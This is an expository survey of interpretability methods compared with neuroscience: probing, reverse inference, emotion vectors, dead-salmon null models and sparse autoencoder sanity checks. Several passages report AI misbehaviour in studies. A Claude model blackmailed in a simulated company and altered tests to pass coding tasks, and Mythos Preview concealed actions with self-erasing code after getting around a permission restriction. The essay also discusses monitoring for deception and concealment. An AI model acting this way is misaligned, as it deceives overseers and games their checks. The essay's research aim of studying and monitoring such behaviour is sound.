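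Patrawala and colleagues think that corrections between layers may explain why steering needs such large values. They estimated how a layer responds to a small addition of size δ along various directions. If the response is λδ, then (1 + λ)δ remains after that layer. They looked at the fifty directions in which the previous layer's output was largest, which together accounted for just over 15% of its variance. Many of these had a λ near −1, so the next layer removed almost the whole addition, which should make steering along them difficult. Others had a λ near 0.5, so the addition grew by half. Patrawala and colleagues suggest steering along directions in which the next layer leaves the addition unchanged, but they have not yet tried this. If they are right, GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models, which lack these corrections, should also respond to smaller steering values than the other five families.

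## Does information found in activations tell us what a model is doing?

Ablation, patching and steering all change a model's activations. Researchers can also leave the activations as they are and see what they can read from them. For example, a simple classifier might be able to tell from one layer's activations whether a sentence is in the past tense. It doesn't follow that the layer represents tense and that the model uses this information. Neuroscientists have made similar inferences from brain scans since about 2001, and their critics have explained in some detail why those inferences fail.

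### Decoding brains and probing networks

A functional MRI scanner measures a signal related to blood flow in many small cubes of brain tissue, or voxels. Older analyses averaged this signal over a whole region. Multivoxel pattern analysis, also known as decoding, looks at the pattern across the voxels. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, illustrate it with an imaginary experiment in which people look at stripes that tilt one way or the other. Each scan gives a list of numbers x₁ to xₙ, one per voxel. Using some of the scans, software finds weights and a constant b for which the sum

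w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

tends to be positive for one tilt and negative for the other. The researcher then tries these weights on the remaining scans. If the sign is right more often than chance, the region's activity contains information about the tilt.

A linear probe is the same calculation with a layer's activations in place of the voxels. Its data are much better, because a voxel combines the activity of a huge number of cells, while a probe gets the exact value of every unit.

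Decoding can reveal information that averages hide. One part of the visual cortex responds so strongly to faces that researchers regarded it as a specialised face module. Haxby and colleagues (2001) left this part out of their analysis and could still detect faces from activity in the rest of the same visual pathway.

Many neuroscientists assumed that if we can decode some information from a pattern of activity, we have strong evidence that the pattern represents it. Ritchie and colleagues call this assumption the decoder's dictum. In their sense, a pattern represents something only if it carries the information and plays a role in the system because of it. The usual defence of the dictum is that a linear classifier does roughly what a single cell could do with the pattern as its input, so the brain could read whatever the classifier can.

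Ritchie and colleagues reply that a linear classifier will use any difference between two sets of scans, whether or not the brain uses it. The primary visual cortex, V1, has columns of cells that respond most strongly to different angles, and decoders can read the angle of a stripe from scans of V1. But typical voxels are too coarse to pick out these columns, so nobody is sure what the decoders are using. It could be a slight imbalance in the columns that each voxel happens to sample, a bias in how V1 maps the visual field, or activity at the edges of the picture. V1 does represent angles, so the dictum gives the right answer here, though the decoders may be relying on something other than the columns.

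Decoding accuracy can point to the wrong brain region. Most cells in visual area MT respond to the direction of movement, compared with fewer than half of those in V1, yet one study decoded motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and only 65% from MT. Failing to decode information doesn't reliably show that it is absent, either. Scans of certain face areas in macaques did not reveal whose face the monkey was looking at, although recordings from single cells show that these areas represent identity strongly.

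A decoder can succeed while using a different coding scheme from the system it reads. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* gives a simulated example in which decimal features of numbers were enough to decode patterns that stored the numbers in binary.

One improvement is to check whether the decoded information predicts what people do. In *Finding decodable information that can be read out in behaviour*, Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson (2018) tested whether the classifier that decoded a picture's category from brain activity could also predict how people categorised it. They could decode category throughout the visual brain, but only some of this information predicted behaviour, most strongly at the front of the ventral temporal cortex. In an earlier study, Williams and colleagues similarly found a region where they could decode a shape's category when people answered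 correctly but not when they made a mistake. Activity patterns in the early visual areas were equally informative in both cases.

Ritchie and colleagues accept this as better evidence but don't think it is enough, because information in one region may only be correlated with the information another region uses. For example, activity in V1 predicts whether someone is experiencing a certain visual illusion, but V1 mainly encodes simple properties such as brightness and angle. V1 probably influences the later stages that determine what the person sees.

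### Information that a network has but doesn't use

The signals that leave the eye contain everything the visual system can act on, and later processing can only lose information. A powerful enough classifier could therefore find faces in the retina's output, although the retina doesn't recognise anyone. Probing a language model raises the same problem. A text contains enough information to work out its grammar, so a capable enough probe might be computing the grammar itself rather than detecting that the model has computed it.

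John Hewitt and Percy Liang (2019) proposed control tasks to detect this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "cat" might always be a 7 and "ran" always a 12. A language model has no reason to store these labels, so a probe can do well only by memorising which word has which. They then compared the two scores:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

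Hewitt and Liang tested two probes on the language model ELMo, one linear and one with a hidden layer. Both identified parts of speech with about 97% accuracy. On a control task, which gives each distinct word a random label, the linear probe scored about 71% and the other about 93%. The second probe's success with parts of speech is therefore weak evidence about ELMo, because the probe could learn almost any labelling of words. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between a probe's two scores its selectivity, which is different from the selectivity of a unit.

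A probe that passes this test has found information that is easy to read from the activations, but the model might not use it. In the earlier example, later layers used only the metal direction and not the fur direction. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using training sets in which a property such as the tense of the verb never varied and so couldn't help with the judgement. Probes could still read the property from the trained networks well above chance. Much of this information came from the word vectors that the networks started with, rather than from learning the task.

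Elazar and colleagues (2021) tested use directly, with a method they named amnesic probing. They trained a linear probe for a property, took the direction u that it relied on (scaled to length 1), and removed that direction from each activation vector h:

h → h − (u · h)u

After this step, every input has the value zero along u. A new probe may still find the property along another direction, so they repeated the procedure until linear probes failed, and then had the model BERT predict words from what was left. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions, since losing that many could do damage by itself. Removing part-of-speech information harmed BERT's predictions far more than removing random directions did. Removing information about where phrases begin and end made almost no difference, although probes could detect it accurately. Across the properties they tested,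 a probe's accuracy poorly predicted how much BERT relied on the property.

This method is an ablation and has the same problems as other ablations. The directions that a probe uses for parts of speech may also carry other information that BERT needs, and a nonlinear layer may recover a property that no linear probe can find. But the method at least tests whether BERT uses the information, which a probing score cannot show.

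### From an active region to a mental process

Brain imagers often reason in the opposite direction from an experiment. They see activity in a region that previous studies have linked with some mental process, and conclude that the process is taking place. Poldrack, in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), called this reverse inference. One of the examples was a study of rats which found more activity in part of the brain's reward system while mothers suckled their pups than when they received cocaine, and concluded that suckling was more rewarding. This is logically invalid, because other processes can activate the same region. It can still provide some evidence, and Poldrack used Bayes' rule to calculate how much:

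P(process | active) = P(active | process) × P(process) / [P(active | process) × P(process) + P(active | no process) × P(no process)]

To estimate these probabilities for language and Broca's area, the best-known language area, Poldrack searched a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons. The area was active in 166 of the 869 comparisons that involved language (19%) and in 199 of the 2,353 that didn't (8.5%). The ratio of the two percentages, about 2.3, is called the Bayes factor, and statisticians conventionally regard anything below 3 as weak evidence. If we start with a 50% probability that a task involves language, seeing the area active raises it to 69%. But only 27% of the comparisons in the database involved language, so if we picked one at random and found the area active, the probability that it involved language would be 166 out of 365, or 45%, which is less than even.

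The same reasoning applies to a learned feature in a language model. Suppose researchers have labelled a feature "deception". It is active in 90% of a model's deceptive answers and in 5% of its honest ones, and 1% of all answers are deceptive. In 10,000 answers we would expect:

| | Feature active | Feature inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Honest answers | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
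| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

When the feature is active, the model is being deceptive in 90 of 585 cases, or about 15%. The Bayes factor is 90%/5% = 18, which counts as strong evidence of deception, but the model is still probably not being deceptive because honest answers are so much more common.

Such a feature could be very useful for choosing which answers to examine, since a reviewer who read only the 585 would see 90% of the deceptive ones. But an active feature isn't enough on its own to show that the model is being deceptive. Poldrack suggests two remedies for brain imaging that also apply to language models. One is to find a more selective signal. If the feature were active in only 0.1% of honest answers, about 90% of the answers that activated it would be deceptive. The other is to use the signal where the process is already likely for other reasons. In a setting where 20%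 of answers are deceptive, 82% of the answers that activated the original feature would be deceptive.

A second feature with the same error rates would raise the probability from 15% to 77% if the two made their mistakes independently, but they probably wouldn't. Two features labelled "deception" might well both be active when the model honestly summarises a fraud trial or writes dialogue for a villain. The label doesn't distinguish between a text about deception and a model that is deceiving someone.

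Researchers often label a feature by reading the passages where it is most active, which does not directly estimate either percentage. Hollowell (2026), *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, examined what this practice finds for 171 emotion directions in Google's Gemma 2 27B. At least 52% of the directions peaked on tokens that do not express a concept. Even in documents containing the emotion's name, the peak fell on that word only 6.1% of the time.

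The directions were generally active around emotionally relevant passages. Earlier researchers had found that models summarise a passage's sentiment at neutral places such as punctuation and names, which could explain some of the odd peaks. But anyone who labelled these directions from the peak tokens alone would often be wrong.

### The emotion vectors in Claude

Hollowell was repeating part of a study by Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, which has become the main test of how far one can go from a labelled direction to a psychological claim. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 205,200 short stories, each depicting one of 171 emotions. They ran the stories through the model and recorded the activations from the fiftieth token onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent. The vector for an emotion e is a difference of two averages:

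vₑ = average activations on stories about e − average activations over all 171 emotions

They also removed directions that explained half the variation in the model's activations on emotionally neutral dialogues, so that the vectors would depend less on things unrelated to emotion.

The two directions along which the vectors varied most resemble dimensions psychologists use to describe emotions. The first accounted for about 27% of the variation and had a correlation of 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. The second accounted for about 14% and had a correlation of 0.66 with ratings of arousal, meaning how agitated or calm each emotion is.

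Steering along the vectors changed what the model did. In a simulated company where Claude could use blackmail, it did so 22% of the time without steering. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that raising the "desperate" vector while suppressing the "calm" one increased this to 72%, and that the opposite steering reduced it to 0%. Raising the "desperate" vector also made the model more likely to cheat on programming tasks, for example by altering the tests its code had to pass.

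Sofroniew and colleagues concluded that the model has "functional emotions", meaning patterns of behaviour modelled on those of emotional humans and driven by internal representations of emotion concepts. They wrote that functional emotions may work quite differently from human emotions and don't imply that the model feels anything. They also found no sign of a lasting emotional state. *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026) explains that the vectors track whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, whether it belongs to the user, a fictional character or the model.

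The word "emotion" suggests both conclusions they rejected, that there is a feeling and that it lasts. "Functional" suggests another, that these representations do for the model what emotions do for people. In The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about 'emotions'?*, Nicole Rust compares this use of "emotion" to the use of "memory" for a laptop, which stores information without experiencing remembering. The essay suggests that a different word would probably have been better, but that good alternatives are hard to find. "Memory" works for laptops because everyone agrees what a laptop's memory is supposed to do, but psychologists don't agree what emotions are for, so whether a model has functional emotions depends on whose list of functions one uses.

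Replacing the words with their definitions turns "Desperation made the model blackmail people" into "the model blackmailed people more often when researchers added to its activations a vector equal to the average difference between its activations on stories about desperation and on stories about other emotions". Steering supports the second claim, but it doesn't show that the model was desperate. It also doesn't show that the vector explains the blackmail that occurred without steering, for the reasons that apply to any artificial stimulation.

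Rust describes a case in which the "desperate" vector became active when Claude noticed that it had used much of its computing budget. Claude then reasoned that it should be efficient, and Rust thinks the vector guided this decision. But nobody intervened on the vector in that example, so the shrinking budget could have caused both the vector's activity and the decision.

The resemblance to human emotions is also easier to produce than it sounds. Hollowell repeated the analysis with new stories written by Claude and a version of Gemma trained only to predict text. The two main directions accounted for almost the same shares of the variation as in the original study, 26.7% and 13.4%. The first correlated with human ratings of pleasantness at 0.72. The second correlated with ratings of arousal at 0.67, but only in later layers and with all 171 emotions included, so Hollowell doesn't count it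 as replicated.

Much of this arrangement already existed in Gemma's token embeddings, the fixed vectors the model looks up before any processing. The correlation there was 0.48 for pleasantness but only 0.18 for arousal. Psychologists found in the 1950s that how good and how active something seems are among the main dimensions of word meaning, and others later recovered such ratings from simple statistical models of text. So a map of emotions like the human one shows that a model has learned how people use emotion words, but it isn't enough to conclude that the model has emotions, because a lookup table can have a rough version of the same map.

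Steering is stronger evidence of what a model is doing, provided that a random change of the same size to its activations doesn't have the same effect. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) includes this control. Vectors derived from pictures selectively changed which emotions a model reported in images, while random vectors of equal length and vectors at right angles to the emotion vectors did not. Steering can also make a model's output incoherent. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), steering towards joy left the text fluent, but steering towards anger produced mostly garbled profanity. Three raters who did not know which text was which still agreed that the tone had shifted as intended.

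### Emotions, concepts or situations?

Goldenberg and Gross, who study emotion in people, argue that the vectors represent emotion concepts and are not functional emotions. One of their reasons is that the vectors are too consistent. Studies of the human brain have mostly failed to find a distinct pattern for each emotion, and the same emotion looks different from one person or occasion to another. They say a single stable vector for fear looks more like the meaning of a word than like an emotion.

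But Sofroniew and colleagues obtained each vector by averaging over many stories, and any set of patterns has an average, however much the patterns vary. The existence of a fear vector therefore can't show that the model represents fear the same way every time. Measuring how much the activations vary between stories about fear would allow a better comparison with the brain studies.

Goldenberg and Gross also argue that emotions reorganise how a person thinks. Fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and these changes last for a while. They say that nothing similar happens in Claude, because the structure of its computation is fixed. But a fixed structure does not rule out such changes. Attention weights depend on the activations, so adding a vector could change which parts of the text later heads draw on. Someone could measure whether raising the "afraid"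 vector concentrates those weights on threatening words. Goldenberg and Gross say they would be persuaded by sustained changes across several kinds of processing, which the experiments on blackmail and cheating did not look for.

Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, offers a rival explanation of the steering results. The model may represent its situation, such as how few options remain or whether anyone is watching, and the emotion vectors may overlap with those representations because people describe such situations in emotional language. Steering with an emotion vector would then change behaviour by changing the model's representation of its situation. If an emotion vector and a situation direction have a cosine similarity of 0.6, adding 10 units of the first also moves the activations 6 units along the second, so we can't tell from the experiment which of them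 changed the behaviour.

In the cheating experiments, raising the "desperate" vector increased cheating while the model's writing stayed composed. Suppressing the "calm" vector also increased cheating, but the model then wrote in agitated bursts with words in capitals. One of Peiris's arguments is that real desperation should have been visible in the first case. But people can be desperate and composed, so the composed writing is only mild evidence against real desperation.

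Another argument concerns a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, trying to prove something unprovable. The "desperate" vector rose during its honest attempts and dropped once it settled on a trivial trick. The "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors then rose as it presented a wrong proof. Peiris finds positive emotions strange here, since the model had achieved nothing, but a student who believes a wrong proof is also pleased with it, so both explanations seem to fit.

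Different kinds of vector had the same effect, which is more telling. In the same model, negative emotion vectors such as "paranoia" made destructive actions less likely, but so did vectors for personality traits such as "perfectionist", which don't imply any particular emotional state. Peiris suggests that both kinds put the model into a careful context, which explains the results more simply than emotion does.

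The two accounts differ about what to monitor. Rising desperation should give a warning if emotions drive bad behaviour, but if situations drive it, a model could conceal what it has done without any emotion vector changing. Anthropic documented two cases of concealment in Mythos Preview, one of which involved code that erased itself after getting around a restriction on the model's permissions. It analysed both using learned features with labels like "concealment", but did not report the emotion vectors. Peiris proposes measuring the emotion vectors in both cases. If they stay flat while the concealment features are active, they are missing something important, although desperation could still contribute to cheating elsewhere.

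The proposed test also relies on labels. Interpreting the result requires knowing how often the "concealment" features are active when the model isn't concealing anything.

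## Do these methods work on systems we already understand?

Nobody has an independent account of what the model is computing, so researchers can't check a label such as "concealment" against the truth, but they can test a method on a system whose workings they already know.

The biologist Yuri Lazebnik got this advice from a high-school mathematics teacher. In *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002), Lazebnik imagined biologists trying to repair a broken transistor radio. It had about a hundred parts, comparable to the number of molecules in a fairly complex signalling pathway inside a cell. The biologists buy a large supply of working radios, sort the parts by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time. Someone finds that the music stops without a long extendable rod and names it the Most Important Component. A student in another laboratory finds that the radio can play without the rod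 but needs a graphite object, the Really Important Component. The two camps argue until someone finds the switch that determines which of the two objects the radio needs. (Both are presumably aerials, for different wavebands.)

These biologists could replace a part that had visibly burnt out. They would probably fail if several adjustable parts were out of tune, because neither the look of the parts nor their connections would reveal the problem. Lazebnik blamed the language biologists use. An engineer's diagram gives the value of every part and follows fixed rules, so any engineer can calculate from it, which nobody can do with a drawing of proteins joined by arrows. Trained networks of the same design differ almost entirely in their tuning, but interpretability researchers have an advantage over the biologists because they can read every weight.

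### Three games on a known chip

Lazebnik's radio was a thought experiment, but Jonas and Kording ran a real test in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They used the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. A team of enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope and traced the connections between its 3,510 transistors accurately enough to simulate it running games. Jonas and Kording treated the transistors as cells and three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as behaviours. The simulation was too slow for anyone to play, so they studied the chip as it started each game.

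Engineers know how this chip works at every level. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then does some arithmetic, changes a number in one of its registers (one-byte stores), or reads or writes memory, as the instruction specifies. Then it fetches the next instruction. Jonas and Kording asked whether the standard methods of neuroscience would lead anyone towards this description.

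For the lesion study, they forced each transistor permanently on, one at a time, and checked whether the chip still drew the first frame of each game. For 1,565 transistors this made no difference, and for 1,560 it stopped all three games. Another 200 stopped two games, and 186 stopped only one. (These numbers add up to 3,511, so one of them must be slightly off.)

Calling some of those 186 "Donkey Kong transistors" would be misleading, because Donkey Kong is a program that the chip reads from a cartridge, while the transistors carry out simple functions such as adding binary digits. Suppose one of them is needed for a certain instruction, and Donkey Kong is the only one of the three games that uses this instruction while starting up. Breaking the transistor then stops only Donkey Kong. If the researchers had tested a fourth game that also used the instruction while starting up, that game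 would have failed too, and the transistor would no longer have looked specific to Donkey Kong.

The 1,565 transistors without an effect aren't necessarily idle either. Forcing a transistor on changes nothing if it is already on whenever it matters, and some transistors may be needed only after the first frame.

The other methods gave results that look much like published findings about brains.

| Method | What Jonas and Kording found | What engineers know |
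|---|---|---|
| Wiring analysis: grouping transistors by their connections | Several "types", such as transistors that store a value and transistors that mostly invert a signal | The chip has only one physical type of transistor |
| Tuning curves: plotting how often a transistor switches on against the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors with strong preferences for certain brightness levels | The five examples shown have no direct role in setting brightness |
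| Correlations among 64 transistors | Almost none between most pairs, but strong coordination across the group | The transistors interact in a very simple way |
| Local averages: adding up the activity in one area of the chip | Rhythms that differed from area to area | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Granger causality: testing whether one area's past activity helps to predict another's | Some correct links, such as from the registers to the accumulator, which holds results of arithmetic | The accumulator also affects the registers, but the analysis of Pitfall missed this |
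| Dimensionality reduction: summarising all the transistors by six patterns over time | Two patterns that matched the chip's clock and one that matched the signal for reading and writing memory | Both signals are real, but they explain little about how the chip processes information |

Granger causality is a sensible method, but it can indicate influence where there is none. It predicts an area's activity from its own past, then adds the past of a second area and checks whether the prediction improves. If it does, the second area is said to influence the first. But if the clock signal reaches area A slightly before area B, A's past will help to predict B even if nothing passes from A to B.

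The tuned transistors had a similar problem. Jonas and Kording thought the transistors' activity probably reflected differences between stages of the game. If the chip runs different instructions at a stage when the picture is darker, a transistor used by those instructions will seem tuned to dark pixels.

Some of the results were useful. The wiring diagram made the simulation possible, and someone who knew nothing about the chip would have been right to conclude that it had a clock. However, Jonas and Kording compared six patterns with 25 known signals, or 150 pairs, and they chose six because that number gave the most interpretable results. A neuroscientist also wouldn't have a list of the correct signals to compare with.

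### Is a chip a fair test?

Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* reports that when Jonas presented the work at a workshop, some scientists said they had had the same idea years before, and others said it attacked a straw man. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". A brain can respond differently to the same situation, it has many circuits that can compensate for each other, and its connections change whenever it learns. Sejnowski thinks that in a brain "the software is the hardware", whereas in a chip the two are separate.

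Jonas and Kording accept that brains and chips are very different and advise caution in generalising from one to the other, but they argue that many of the differences should make the chip easier to study. It has one kind of component, no randomness and far fewer parts than a brain, and the simulation gives access to all of them. If a method fails under these conditions, its defenders should explain why it would succeed in a brain.

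This answers the points about complexity and randomness well, but the point about software less well. Evolution and learning can adapt part of a brain to something the animal does, so a lesion there may reveal a real specialisation of a kind that a general-purpose chip doesn't have. Language models seem to fall in between. Training adapts their weights to particular abilities, as learning does in a brain, but the same weights must also follow whatever instructions are in the prompt. A unit that matters for only one of three prompts could therefore be specialised for that prompt's subject, or it could be the equivalent of a Donkey Kong transistor. Testing it on many more prompts would help to tell which.

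Another objection is that starting a game is too crude a behaviour, because it uses so many of the chip's functions at once. Jonas and Kording agree that lesions would be more informative if they could make the chip repeat a single operation, but reply that neuroscientists have the same difficulty, since even a simple task for an animal involves perception, attention and movement. Interpretability researchers can study narrower behaviours. Wang and colleagues, for example, compared sentences that differed only in their names.

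Jonas and Kording also think that better theories would have helped, because someone who knew that processors contain adders could have searched for one. They conclude only that neuroscientists wouldn't manage to understand a chip with their current approaches.

### What do researchers gain from full access?

Chris Olah's *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists ways in which artificial networks are easier to study than brains. The simulated chip had several of the same advantages.

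| Advantage of artificial networks | Did the chip study have it? |
|---|---|
| Researchers can record every unit's response to any number of inputs, without noise | Yes, although it used only three games |
| They can read every connection and its strength | Yes |
| Many units share the same weights, so there are fewer different ones to study | In part, since the chip's design repeats small circuits |
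| Software can construct an input that strongly activates a chosen unit | No |
| Researchers can remove, set or edit any part | Yes, but Jonas and Kording only forced transistors on |
| Everyone can study exactly the same network | Yes |

Olah adds, as a bonus, that experiments on networks raise fewer ethical problems than experiments on animals.

Complete recordings, a complete wiring diagram and precise lesions were not enough to explain the chip, so we can't infer from full access to a language model that the standard methods will explain the model. This doesn't refute Olah, who argued that these advantages make the work easier and that researchers should exploit them ruthlessly. The more promising items on the list are the ones that the chip study lacked or didn't use.

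Shared weights greatly reduce the number of different units to study in an image network, because a unit that detects an edge in one corner has copies for every other part of the picture. Olah estimates that the early layers of InceptionV1 have only about 1,000 different units, compared with about 150 million cells in human V1. A person can study 1,000 units individually. Transformers also use the same weights at every position in a text, but a large one still has far too many different units to study this way.

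Constructed inputs address the problem with the tuning curves on the chip, where brightness and the stage of the game changed together. The software starts from random noise and changes the picture step by step to make the unit more active, so whatever appears in the picture is there because it increased the unit's activity. However, the result depends on the constraints that keep the picture looking natural. The method is also harder to use with text, because words can't be changed by tiny amounts.

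Editing a system allows the most demanding test, which is to rebuild part of it by hand. Olah cites 2021 work in which Cammarata and others did this with a large piece of a vision network and put the result into the model. In the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, he calls the ability to write the weights by hand "a very high standard for understanding". This is close to Lazebnik's standard of repairing the radio. A misleading label would probably fail it, because someone who believed in Donkey Kong transistors could not use that belief to design a working replacement for one. So far, Cammarata's example covers only part of one vision network.

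Researchers can also test a method on a version of a network made without whatever they are looking for, a check Olah's list doesn't mention. If the method finds it anyway, the method is flawed or the researchers are drawing the wrong conclusion from its results.

### A dead salmon and a random network

The best-known test of this kind comes from brain imaging. In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found voxels in the salmon whose signal appeared to track the task.

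The mistake was to run a great many statistical tests without allowing for their number. If there is nothing to find and each test has a false-alarm rate of α, then the chance of at least one false alarm in m independent tests is:

1 − (1 − α)ᵐ

With a false-alarm rate of 5% and 100 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is over 99%, and we would expect about five. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05%.

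*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reproduces the problem in a language model. The researchers randomised all of BERT's weights, ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and averaged the activations over each sentence. They then tested whether the main directions of variation in the activations correlated with whether the review was favourable. Without a correction, which they deliberately omitted, several of these correlations were statistically significant. A probe trained on the same activations also predicted the verdict better than chance.

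Correcting for the number of tests should remove the correlations, but the probe's success has a different cause. A random network still maps each input word to the same vector every time. The average over a sentence therefore depends on which words it contains, and words like "awful" are good clues to the label. The network only passed these clues on, and the probe learned to use them from the labelled examples.

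The remedy is to compare the trained network with random ones instead of with guessing. Researchers apply the same method to B randomised copies of the network and count how many score at least as well as the original:

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

If none of 100 copies does as well, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. Twenty copies are enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05.

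This test changed the results for three kinds of probe. For sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer was distinguishable from the random copies. Later layers did tend to do better. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies. The other layers may still contain the information, because much of it is already in the word vectors and survives random processing.

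The third probe estimated the latitude and longitude of places from their names in a small Pythia model. The researchers kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the later blocks. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and random blocks reduced this to about 38%. Most of what a probe finds in this model therefore comes from the word vectors, but the trained blocks also contribute, since the last trained layers did clearly better than the random ones.

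A network with random weights is one kind of null model, and other kinds test different things. Randomising a single block tests whether that block matters. Rotating a layer's activations at random preserves the information but removes any special role for individual units. Shuffling the labels shows how well a probe can do when there is nothing to learn, much like Hewitt and Liang's control tasks. A copy of the network saved partway through training can show whether a property appeared early or late.

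*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four kinds of failure that people often call by one name, fragility. Most of the examples in the last column are familiar from other methods.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on chance, such as the sample or the random seed, or lacks a statistical correction | The uncorrected correlations in the random BERT |
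| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits badly | Using a single direction to describe days of the week that a model arranges in a circle |
| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | Two circuits with no units in common, each of which reproduces the network's answers |
| Mismatch with the claim | The researcher measures one thing and makes a claim about another | Reading a property with a probe and concluding that the network uses it |

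Ordinary statistics can deal with the first of these, and null models with much of the last. Neither solves non-identifiability, since two rival circuits could both beat every random network. More varied experiments sometimes solve it. Suppose two parts each copy the input, and either can turn on the output. If a researcher turns on one part while the input is off, the output turns on too. An explanation that mentions only the other part wouldn't predict this.

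The paper calls the comparison with random networks "a low bar" and recommends that researchers also report their uncertainty and say which explanations remain possible. It exempts exploratory work, which aims to produce hypotheses rather than test them.

The problem in the salmon study is worse for learned features because there are so many of them to test. In an autoencoder with 32,768 features, about 1,600 would seem related to any given property at the 5% level by chance alone. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, corrects for this with knockoffs, which are artificial features that imitate each feature's correlations with the others but add no information about the property. A feature passes only if a classifier relies on it clearly more than on its knockoff. Of the 512 most active features in a small Pythia model, 129 passed as indicators of sentiment,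 with a target of at most 10% false discoveries. Some of the other 383 may duplicate a feature that passed, and others may represent something unrelated to sentiment, so Enkhbayar goes too far in describing them all as noise or spurious correlations.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

A feature can pass statistical tests without revealing anything about what a model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. They scored 100 features from each autoencoder automatically, much as Tigges and colleagues scored units. A language model read a machine-written description of each feature and judged whether marked words in new examples activated it.

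In the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped. In the smallest, the random versions scored noticeably lower, and an earlier study of one-layer transformers also found a clear difference. As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced each word's vector with new random noise each time the word appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance. Random weights therefore don't prevent high scores, as long as each word keeps a consistent vector.

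One possible reason is that the input already has the structure that autoencoders look for. Suppose a word's vector is a sum of a few directions, x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂. Multiplying it by any matrix W gives:

Wx = z₁(Wd₁) + z₂(Wd₂)

The directions have changed, but the strengths z₁ and z₂ are the same, so an autoencoder can still find a sparse description. Nonlinear steps complicate this, and in toy experiments random layers sometimes made the activations easier to describe sparsely than the input. Heap and colleagues do not determine how much each effect contributes.

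The features did differ in how closely they were tied to single words. If pₜ is the share of a feature's activation that falls on token t, the spread across tokens can be measured by the entropy:

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

A feature active on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy increased in later layers, as we would expect if the features there responded to something that different words have in common. In the random models, it generally stayed low. Entropy is only a rough measure of abstraction, though, because the control with fresh noise also had high entropy.

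A good automatic score therefore shows that someone can describe when a feature is active. It doesn't show that training produced the feature or that the model computes anything with it. Even in a random network, a feature might track the word "cat", and a description saying so could be accurate. Heap and colleagues argue that these scores aren't enough to establish that autoencoders find learned features in trained models. They don't deny that autoencoders do find them.

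Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, restricted what the autoencoder could learn and left the language model unchanged. In one version, they fixed its dictionary of directions at random values. In another, they fixed the encoder weights that largely determine when each dictionary element is active. In a third, they let the directions change but required them to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values. On Gemma 2 2B, the restricted autoencoders came close to ordinary ones on several standard measures.

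| Measure | Restricted | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the variation in activations that the autoencoder reproduces | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automatic interpretability score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Reading known concepts from a few elements | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These results are strong evidence against using the measures as proof that a dictionary matches the model's own features. But the third version is less random than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can also have a similarity of 0.6 to some perpendicular direction learned in training. Two unrelated directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so this autoencoder can still learn a great deal. And if only the dictionary is fixed, training can still determine when each element is active, which is what the interpretability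 score measures.

### Test beds with a known answer

Testing a method on a random network can reveal false positives, but researchers need a system with a known answer to learn whether the method finds what is there.

Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations by adding together features they had chosen. They used 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They counted a feature as recovered if some dictionary element had a cosine similarity of more than 0.8 with it. When all the features were equally common, three of four types of autoencoder reproduced about 67% of the variation but recovered almost none of the features; one recovered 3 of the 3,200. The fourth type, which keeps exactly the k largest strengths for every input, recovered 99.9% of the features.

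That success shows that the task was possible. The other three types had enough information to find the features, but found a different description that reconstructed the activations reasonably well. When some features were much more common than others, as is likely in language, all four types reproduced about 71% of the variation. The best recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, mostly the most common ones. This result suggests that these methods could miss a rare but dangerous feature, although the test activations were sums of independent features and real ones may not be.

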